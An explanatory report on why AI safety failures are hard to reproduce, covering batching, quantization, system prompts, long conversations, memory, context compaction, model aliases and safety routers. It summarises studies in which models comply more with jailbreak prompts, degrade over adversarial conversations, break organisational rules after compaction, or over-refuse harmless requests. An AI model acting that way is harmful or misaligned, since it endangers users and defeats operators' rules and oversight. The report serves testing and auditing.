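Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how easily batching could change an answer. If the first token of a refusal had a logged probability of 99.9%, batching is unlikely to have changed the decision at that point, but at 51% it is a plausible cause. The engineer would also have to check later tokens, because answers can diverge after a hundred tokens, as they did in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment.

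### How often batching changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines refusals directly in four linked studies. Each study compared answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 under different batch conditions, so sampling could not explain the differences.

In the first study, batching changed safety behavior in about 0.16% of cases, or one in 600, after correction for scoring errors. The study covered 31,410 scored results from three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Automated scoring had found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, against 0.14% for the labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which suggested that batching affected refusals in particular. A reviewer then read 63 of the candidate changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. The rest were scoring errors,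 such as counting two differently worded refusals as a change.

A second study, of 15 models and 127,224 records, found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than other abilities. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as other labels. The rate of safety flips ranged from 0 to 2.39% across models, and flips toward refusal outnumbered flips toward compliance by 159 to 81. A model's type of safety training did not predict its flip rate. The best predictor was how often the model's text changed at all when the batch changed (a correlation of 0.91). Developers can check for these text changes without a grader. Automated pattern matching produced the flip rates, with no manual review, so they may be too high in the same way as the original 0.51%.

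The third study tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the answer. It found no overall effect, but it could not have detected a difference smaller than 4.7 percentage points, which is about thirty times the corrected rate in the first study. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 were toward unsafe answers, the opposite direction from the second study. With so few flips, this result is better treated as a reason to run a larger test than as a finding about chatbots in general.

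In the fourth study, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study, using two software setups on the same type of GPU. With the standard software, 22 labels and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels (GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size), no labels or texts changed. This is good evidence for He's explanation, under which these kernels should prevent all such changes. It doesn't show how common the flips are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had flipped before.

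The standard software reproduced a flip in only 40% of these cases, and 15 of those 22 flips went in the original direction. Some of the original flips may have been scoring errors. Still, an engineer with the right prompt, model and software could easily run such a case once and see nothing wrong.

All the rates come from small models, and the correction to 0.16% relies on one reviewer's judgment of 63 cases. Kadadekar did not test very large models or models that run across many chips, as those behind the main chatbots do. The effect can be larger for other kinds of task. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems, or 2.5%. Worked solutions are long and offer many chances for a near tie, whereas the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses.

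### Why the seed study found so many more flips

Larsen's result at the same temperature is almost fifty times Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the two studies counted different things. In the latest version of Larsen's paper, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 across the four models. The first version gave 9.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B only.

Kadadekar compared pairs of answers, while Larsen ran each prompt five times and counted a flip if the labels weren't all the same. If each run has a small probability *q* of giving a prompt its less common label, the probability of a disagreement is about 2*q* with two runs and 5*q* with five, so the extra runs alone can make the flip rate up to 2.5 times as high. Larsen also treated partial answers as a separate label, which more than doubled the flip rate across all temperatures. If it did the same at temperature 0, removing both effects would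 lower Larsen's 7.8% to about 1.4%, within the range Kadadekar found for 15 models with automated scoring.

The prompts also differed. Larsen's included many requests that models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer, such as those for song lyrics. A set with more of these borderline requests will produce more flips on any server.

Grader error accounts for some of the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the answers from all four models at its default temperature of 1, so its verdicts were partly random too. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the grader gave mixed labels to 9 of those sets. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0, or 11%, therefore came from the grader. If the grader was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have produced about 51 flips. With Llama, it gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 identical sets. Grader error might therefore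 explain more than half of Qwen's flips and hardly any of Llama's. Larsen could not run this check for the other two models.

Neither 0.16% nor 7.8% is a good estimate for a commercial chatbot. A tester comparing two services would need to use the same prompts, number of runs and grader for both, and to read the apparent flips, as Kadadekar's reviewer did.

### What repeatable arithmetic costs

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on the Thinking Machines Lab work after finding that a temperature of 0 did not make their software's output repeatable.

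These modes are slow because they can't always use the fastest method for each batch. On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, Xin and colleagues found that producing a token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as usual in SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's, depending on the load. A server also can't easily turn the mode on for just one customer. According to *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed the mode to a batch forced all the other requests onto the slow programs and cut total output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly limit such modes to debugging and verification.

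Newer research systems are much faster. Detent, Xin and colleagues' system, keeps the fast programs but fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, and takes 4% to 17% longer per token than standard software. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the calculation keeps the same shape, and produces 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software in the same time. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape of the batch, adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's running time, though in tests with only four requests per batch. If these results hold up in large services, it would be practical for a company to leave repeatable arithmetic on all the time.

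A company can reliably reproduce a failure with a batch-invariant mode only if the mode was already on when the failure happened. A company that turns it on after a complaint will get a repeatable answer, but it may not be the one the user got, because the original calculation used different arithmetic. At temperatures above 0, the company also needs the seed. With seeds fixed, Xin and colleagues could replay sampled answers bit for bit, even in different batches.

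Repeatable arithmetic makes safety failures reproducible, but it doesn't make a model safer. At temperature 0 on the same configuration, the model will either always refuse a borderline prompt or always comply with it, and that response may be wrong.

### Compressed models

Batching changes individual decisions, but there is little evidence so far that it changes the overall failure rate much. Compression can change that rate. One form of compression, quantization, stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the memory needed to about a quarter but limits each stored weight to sixteen possible values. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed this way. Because the rounding is in the stored weights, it is the same on every run, and averaging over more runs won't remove its effect.

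Compressing a model can make it refuse far fewer harmful requests without making its writing worse, and developers often check only the writing. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine compressed copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality score improved or stayed within two points of the original's. The 68-point drop occurred in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 8.5 points higher on quality than the original. A developer who tested safety only after seeing a problem with quality would probably have released that copy.

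| Format | Copies tested | Quality held but refusals fell 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, by a model's labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M (about 5 to 8 bits) | 16 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (about 4 bits) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (about 3 bits) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (about 2 bits) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

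The last two columns measure refusal differently, and their results don't always match. The Q3_K_S copy in the third column lost 13.6 points on one measure, but no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.2 points on the other. The large losses with AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values, appear on both measures.

Kaya's study suggests that compressing a model doesn't always make it refuse less, even at 4 bits. It compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed copies. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get round a model's safety training), down from 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B produced more harmful content than the original. When Kaya supplied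 the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the copy went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own labels put the increase at 19 percentage points instead of 6, though with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The third model showed no clear change.

To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya altered the original weights by equally large amounts in shuffled or random patterns. The effects of those changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors appeared to shift each model in the opposite direction, though neither reversal was statistically significant by itself. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the specific rounding errors in each copy.

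Ordinary quality checks can miss changes in refusal behavior. In one test, Kaya applied only half of the real rounding error to Llama. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Using an 8-bit copy had an effect more like that of changing the batch. With the first eight tokens supplied, the copy gave exactly the same text as the original for only 7% to 35% of prompts, depending on the model, and the response's safety label changed for 3% to 10%. The changes went both ways, and the overall failure rate stayed about the same. Someone trying to reproduce one user's failure on an 8-bit copy could still easily get a different result.

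Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, but their results differed. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused harmful requests 23 and 21 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no clear change, and Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often. The studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. But two copies made by the same method can also contain different rounding errors, so an engineer who knows only that a user had "Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit, GPTQ" may test the wrong copy.

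## How system prompts, conversation history and memory change the answer

Even with the right copy of the model and repeatable arithmetic, an engineer can get a different decision if the model is given different text. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, November 2026) measured how much the system prompt alone can change that decision. The study tested 13 models on the same requests, with 72 different system prompts and with none. The prompts set eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Some were vague, and others spelled out when to refuse and what to do when in doubt.

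### Better judgment or more refusals

If a new system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It uses the hit rate *H*, which here is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. From these come two numbers:

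*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first number, discriminability, is 0 for a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and rises as the model gets better at separating them. The second, the criterion, falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse.

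System prompts mostly changed the criterion, which is the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Discriminability, which is how well a model separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer, changed less, and the direction varied by model. The clearest difference was between 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse but did not reliably improve discriminability.

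The table converts these averages back into refusals. The first two rows assume a discriminability of 2.37, about the average in the study, and the third assumes a better model.

| | Harmful requests refused, per 1,000 | Harmless requests refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that puts answering first | 736 | 41 |
| Prompt that puts refusing first | 811 | 69 |
| Prompt that puts answering first, model with a discriminability of 3 | 828 | 20 |

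If a product receives 10,000 requests that sound sensitive and 100 of them are harmful, switching from the first prompt to the second would stop about 8 more harmful requests and turn away about 270 more harmless ones. An engineer who rewrites a system prompt after a complaint and sees the bad answer disappear should therefore also test the new prompt on harmless requests.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. It explained 91% of the variation in discriminability that the other factors left over, and the prompt's priority explained 8%. For the criterion, the figures were 94% and 29%. So testing the wrong model may be a worse mistake than testing the wrong system prompt, although the models a router chooses between probably differ less from one another than these did.

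The evidence on commercial models is limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on 850 requests each, but they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 each. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did most of the grading, and a person who checked 105 answers from the commercial models agreed with the final label on 72. The test prompts were also only one to a few sentences long and set one priority each, while a product's system prompt usually combines many priorities.

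### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation with ChatGPT grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened.

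Researchers have since measured the decline in other models. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user. Depending on the model and request, a safety classifier judged 85% to 100% of the first answers safe, 38% to 61% of the sixth, and 15% to 44% of the fifty-first.

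The simulated user's messages became milder later in the conversations, yet the answers kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters as well as the latest message. But a mild message can still refer back to a harmful request, and they did not test the idea directly by giving the late messages to a model without the history.

Safety doesn't always decline steadily over a conversation. In *TAF-MED* (2026), which covers 4,000 three-turn conversations about medical self-treatment, the share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. At least one answer was unsafe in 2,864 of the conversations, and a tester who graded only the last answer would have missed 742 of them.

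A firm refusal at the start of a conversation is only limited evidence that later answers will be safe. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether or not the first answer was safe, although a statistical model in the paper linked safer first answers to safer conversations. Refusals may be especially hard to maintain under pressure. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when a user kept suggesting wrong answers to medical questions, models were worse at sticking to a correct decision not to answer than to a correct answer.

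Models can also become too cautious over several turns. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested models with simulated children and found that the models' answers got worse mainly because they contained more generic refusals and less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase.

### The same message after different histories

In most of these experiments the later messages differ from the earlier ones, so the length of the conversation is hard to separate from its content. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* by sending the same 12 messages to five models with either no history, the first 50 turns of a conversation, or all 116 turns of it. In that conversation, a researcher played a man who comes to believe that he lives in a simulation. People then rated the answers for risk from 0 to 3.

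GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of the history and 2.12 with all of it. It denied being conscious when it had no history but claimed to be an emerging mind when it had the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to protect the user as the history grew, probably because the longer history contained more signs that he was unwell. Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest model with no history, and its score did not change significantly when history was added. Nicholls and colleagues used only one conversation and collected just one answer for most of the combinations they tested, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

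*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers stopped each transcript after a user's message and had a model write the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer transcripts also contain more of the original chatbot's bad answers, which a model might copy. After adjusting for that, they still found that 100 extra messages made models about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm. They found no clear effect on how often models helped with harm.

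Some differences between models appear only late in a conversation. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month in which a simulated user slides toward psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated the situation as a possible mental health problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. A ten-message test would have found no difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure. Each model went through the script only once, so chance may have shifted the exact days.

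### What OpenAI has reported since

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also put the new model's reliability in longer, harder conversations at over 95%. Zahn noted that "reliable" here means the model followed OpenAI's own specification. These percentages don't translate into failure rates for ordinary users. OpenAI built the mental health tests it published with the update around cases its earlier models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

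In May 2026 OpenAI reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It gave no starting rates, but if the 50% figure means the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% before. In that case, either this test was much harder than the one behind the 95% figure or the product had become worse in between. Outsiders can't tell which from the published numbers.

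Independent experiments can't settle how a consumer app behaves, because most use simulated users, open models or APIs. A simulated user may be more persistent than a real one, and an API test usually leaves out the app's system prompt, memory and router. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared 20-turn conversations held in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API. GPT-4o's undesirable behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, while GPT-5's was somewhat worse in the app. No standard correction would therefore turn an API result into an estimate for the app.

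### Memories and retrieved documents

True and harmless memories can make a model more likely to answer a harmful request. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to five models, first without memories and then with three memories retrieved from a fictional user's everyday chats. They repeated this with five memory systems.

| Model | Harmful answers without memories | With memories, across the five systems |
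|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues attribute this to memories that can make a harmful request seem to have an innocent reason. In a further test with GPT-4o, the failure rate rose mainly when the added memories and the request were about related subjects. The increase also varied with the design of the memory system, and for four of the five models it was smallest with Mem0, which stores more abstract memories. ChatGPT and Claude use different memory systems from those tested, so the size of the effect in them is unknown, though OpenAI has said that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. If the effect is similar, a tester with a new account would see failures much less often than an established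 user.

Memory can also make a product safer. OpenAI tested its safety summaries, notes that carry information about signs of danger from one chat to the next, in cases that spanned several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, so the same account may get a different answer to the same message after a note expires.

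There is less evidence on how ordinary retrieved documents affect refusals. In some system prompts, Gupta and Tanwisuth told models to treat quoted or retrieved text as information and ignore any instructions in it. The share of answers that visibly did so rose from 0.23% to only 0.96%, but a model can ignore such instructions without mentioning them. When someone reruns a request that involved a web search, the web page may also have changed.

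### When the product shortens the conversation

Models can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, some products replace the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. This is common in agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as email or a database.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether rules survive when an agent's history is compacted into a summary. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then some unrelated work, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history, seven models broke no rules in 189 runs. After a single compaction, they broke them in 30% of runs. In a check of 81 compacted runs, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary omitted it.

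A separate test with GLM-5.1 gives good evidence that the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule with a long, unshortened history. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Compaction also had different effects depending on where the rule appeared. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. It had no effect when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software did not compact.

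Violations fell from 28% to 7% when Chen raised the limit on summary length from 15 words to 300. Most of the increase in violations after compaction involved rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit. Violations rose by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway because of their training, such as revealing private data. Compaction is therefore a more likely cause when an agent ignores a company's own policy than when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon.

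*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in real coding sessions between users and agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet scores on ordinary coding tests barely changed, so a developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its tasks will probably miss the lost rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent may then take actions the user has explicitly forbidden. In Chen's tests, restoring the rule after every compaction eliminated violations. Context can also disappear by accident, as when a bug in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, dropped the model's earlier reasoning.

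### Pasting the last message into a fresh chat

The easiest way to check a complaint is to paste the message that drew the bad answer into a new chat, but the new chat may have a very different failure rate from the original. The original rate was *p*(*s*, *m*, *h*, *u*), where *s* is the system prompt, *m* the memories and retrieved documents, *h* the earlier conversation and *u* the last message. The new chat keeps only *u*, so its rate is *p*(*s′*, *m′*, ∅, *u*), where ∅ means no earlier conversation and *s′* and *m′* are whatever the tester's account has that day. More tries give a more precise estimate of this second rate, not of the original.

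Testing a message in a fresh chat can make a model look safer or less safe than it was in the original conversation. In Nicholls and colleagues' experiment, a fresh chat would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was in the long conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 less safe. The router may also send the message to a different model in a fresh chat, because a message that was clearly sensitive after an hour of conversation may look harmless by itself.

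Pasting the whole transcript into one message helps only partly, because the model's earlier answers then appear as text from the user. An API lets the tester mark each turn as the user's or the model's, as Nicholls and colleagues did. But the transcript still lacks the memories and any hidden summary. If the product had compacted the conversation, the full transcript also contains text that the model did not have at the time, possibly including the rule it broke.

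Moore and colleagues' results show how much such a rerun can differ from the original. The chatbots in the original transcripts, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 86.2% of the replies tested for it. When GPT-4o wrote new replies at the same points, the rate was 50.3%. Some of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the transcripts. If a chatbot endorses a delusion half the time and researchers keep only the cases in which it did, a rerun will find about half as many even if nothing else has changed. The rest may come from system prompts, memories and model versions missing from the transcripts. Only the company could separate the two causes, by rerunning the conversations with their original context, and only if it had logged that context.

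## What a model name fixes and what can change behind it

A tester who has the whole original context must still send it to the same model that answered the user. She requests that model by name through the API, so her result depends on what the provider keeps fixed behind the name.

### What a snapshot promises

According to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behavior stays consistent. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stronger promise from OpenAI, that it "won't make changes that impact the outputs" of a pinned model. The paper adds that nobody has yet shown how well this holds in practice.

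Both promises cover only the model. An API developer can keep her own system prompt fixed, but the provider runs the safety filters and can update them without renaming the model, as Anthropic did with its biology filter in August 2026.

A model's name also doesn't reliably show whether the version is fixed. The names of older OpenAI snapshots include a date, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. OpenAI's changelog calls "chat-latest" a snapshot, although it is an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and had moved it to newer versions four times by 7 October, so a tester who ran the same prompts on it in May and October was comparing different models.

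When OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-realtime-mini" in January 2026, it told developers which snapshot to request if they wanted the old version. The dates of alias changes aren't always easy to find. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer received a list of the current aliases and had to ask again for the dates they had changed. Product names in ChatGPT identify a model even less precisely. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant and kept the name, as it had with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

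Software around the model can change too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the API on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug in the way both models received images and advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations. If a user attached a photo to a harmful request on 23 September and a tester sent the same photo to the same model name a week later, the model would have received different input. In February, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. Depending on how it did that, the order of the arithmetic may have changed.

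### Seeds and fingerprints

For a while OpenAI gave outsiders some help with both problems. In November 2023 it introduced a seed that developers could set and a "system fingerprint", a code in each response that identified the serving configuration. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, the outputs would "mostly be identical". OpenAI expected its own updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year.

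A matching seed and fingerprint were always a weak guarantee of identical answers. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns that answers often still vary somewhat. This is consistent with the effect of batching, which neither the seed nor the fingerprint controls.

OpenAI now plans to remove both the seed and the fingerprint. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older text API, marks them as deprecated. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer who found no way to set a seed in the newer Responses API asks what to use instead. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't let developers choose a temperature. The fingerprint may be the greater loss, because it could show testers that the serving setup had changed even if they never used a seed.

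### Which filter ran

OpenAI's API has two kinds of safety check. Developers have much more control over the first, moderation scores, which rate the input and output for harmful content, because they choose whether to request the scores and how to act on them. In October 2025, OpenAI retired the numbered moderation model "text-moderation-007" along with two aliases, "stable" and "latest". Since June 2026, developers have been able to request scores in the same call that generates an answer, a feature the changelog lists under the name "omni-moderation-latest". A developer who uses that alias has to save the original scores, because the same text may score differently after an update.

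OpenAI also runs its own classifiers, which can stop a request whatever the developer wants. *Safety checks* says that they sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and that the enforcement criteria may change with real-world usage or new model releases. It describes no way to choose a classifier's version or find out which one ran. OpenAI says the safeguards for its cybersecurity models are "still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate work. The error code "cyber_policy" identifies the kind of safeguard that acted, much as Anthropic's API names the filter that blocked a request.

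Fortune (2025) described a set of OpenAI classifiers that apply a written policy to new content, so a business using them can change their decisions by editing the policy, without retraining the model. To reproduce a decision from this kind of filter, a tester needs both the model version and the exact policy text in force at the time.

### When the model is gone

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialized variants such as the chat versions. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 will shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. A lawsuit about one of its answers could easily last longer. OpenAI may retire a model faster if safety requires it, so a model with a serious safety fault could be among the first to become unavailable for testing. Some developers may be able to pay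 for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. Retired models caused problems in five of them, and missing files and broken code caused many of the other problems. Only five studies were complete enough to run, and none of those reruns fully reproduced the published results.

In one of the five, the original researchers reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. Angermeir and colleagues ran the test 15 times and never got above 56%. The original study had not named a snapshot, so they used "gpt-4-0613", and they could not tell how much of the gap came from a difference between versions. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that snapshot and for the one they used in three of the other studies, so outsiders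 can no longer rerun most of these tests through the ordinary API.

| What a tester wants to keep fixed | What OpenAI's API offers | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshots, some with dates | Image handling, serving software, availability |
| Latest chat model | The alias chat-latest | The model itself |
| System prompt | The developer writes it | Nothing, unless the developer edits it |
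| Random draws | A deprecated seed, in the older API only | The answer, even with the same seed |
| Serving setup | A deprecated fingerprint that shows some changes | The setup itself |
| Developer's own moderation check | A moderation model chosen by name | The model behind an alias |
| OpenAI's safety classifiers | Error codes for some blocks | Classifiers, criteria and thresholds |

### One score and two thresholds

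Many filters score a text and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the model behind the Dublin screenshot refuses the user's question 97% of the time and writes a harmful answer the other 3%. The output filter scores that harmful answer 0.62 out of 1. On Tuesday the threshold is 0.70, so the answer gets through and the user takes a screenshot. On Wednesday the company lowers the threshold to 0.60, so the filter would now block the same answer.

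On Thursday an engineer runs the prompt 300 times. She can expect about 291 refusals, nine blocked answers and no harmful ones. The rule of three would let her conclude, correctly, that the product's failure rate is now below 1%. But the model still writes the harmful answer 3% of the time. If the app shows the same message for blocks and refusals, she can't see those nine cases, and she may conclude that the screenshot is fake or that somebody has retrained the model. If users then complain about wrongful blocks and the company raises the threshold to 0.65, the failure will come back even though nobody has changed the model.

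A retrained filter can also block this answer at the old threshold of 0.70, for example by scoring it at 0.72. But lowering the threshold only adds blocks, including any harmless answers that score between 0.60 and 0.70, while retraining can move scores in both directions, so the new filter may let through something that the old one caught. An engineer can distinguish the two changes if the logs contain the score and the threshold, but not if they contain only the word "blocked".

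Repeated testing can change the outcome. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. If an outside tester sends a dangerous prompt 300 times, the later runs may therefore fail for a different reason from the earlier ones.

### ChatGPT's safety router

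In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a different model than the one they had selected was answering some of their messages. Many were attached to GPT-4o, which they found warmer than its successor GPT-5, but it no longer seemed to answer their emotional messages. According to The Decoder, users identified a stricter variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety" and what seemed to be a second, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for prompts that might ask for something illegal. One user's technical review found that emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch even when they were harmless, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness.

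Nick Turley confirmed the routing in the statement that Willison reposted on 28 September. He said OpenAI had "started testing" it, and that each switch was temporary and went to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. OpenAI had earlier described this kind of routing as a safeguard for people in acute distress, a much narrower group than everyone who sends an emotional message. Turley did not confirm the model names that users had found, so the evidence for the routing is much stronger than the evidence for specific variants or for how often harmless messages triggered it.

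The router chose a model for each message, so a single conversation could contain answers from two models. Someone trying to reproduce one of those answers with GPT-4o might be testing a model that never wrote it. Asking ChatGPT which model was active didn't settle this, because the question was routed as a new message and the reply might identify the model that answered it instead of the one that wrote the suspicious answer.

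Some products now notify users of such switches. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex switched to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity, for requests that looked like suspicious hacking. The user saw a notice, as in Claude's apps, and the response's model field recorded the change.

The notices for OpenAI's extra biology and cybersecurity checks are less specific. Users may see that a request needs additional checks, along with an offer to retry with a faster model, or they may see "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says that such a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. If a user accepts the offer and then reports the answer with a screenshot, the investigator has to find out which attempt it shows, because the two may have come from different models. API developers have a related problem with some cybersecurity aliases, which can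 point to different models depending on what access OpenAI has approved.

### Watching 189 endpoints

Outsiders can partly check for unannounced changes by a provider. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply. They looked at the log-probabilities rather than the token itself. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens, and some APIs return them on request.

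Because batching makes these numbers fluctuate, the method compares averages. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the average log-probability of token *i* in one set of responses and *b<sub>i</sub>* is its average in another, the difference over *n* tokens is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*|.

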